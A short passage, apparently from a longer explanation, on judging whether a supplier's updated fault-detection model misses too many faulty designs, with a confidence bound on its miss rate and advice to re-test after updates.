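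The result for faulty designs is less certain. The new version missed 2 of the 95 faults that the old one caught, but the true share could be as high as about 6.5%. If missing that many would be unacceptable, the developer needs to test more faulty designs before switching. The check is also worth repeating whenever the supplier updates the model, since an update can change its threshold and its ability to tell sound designs from faulty ones.
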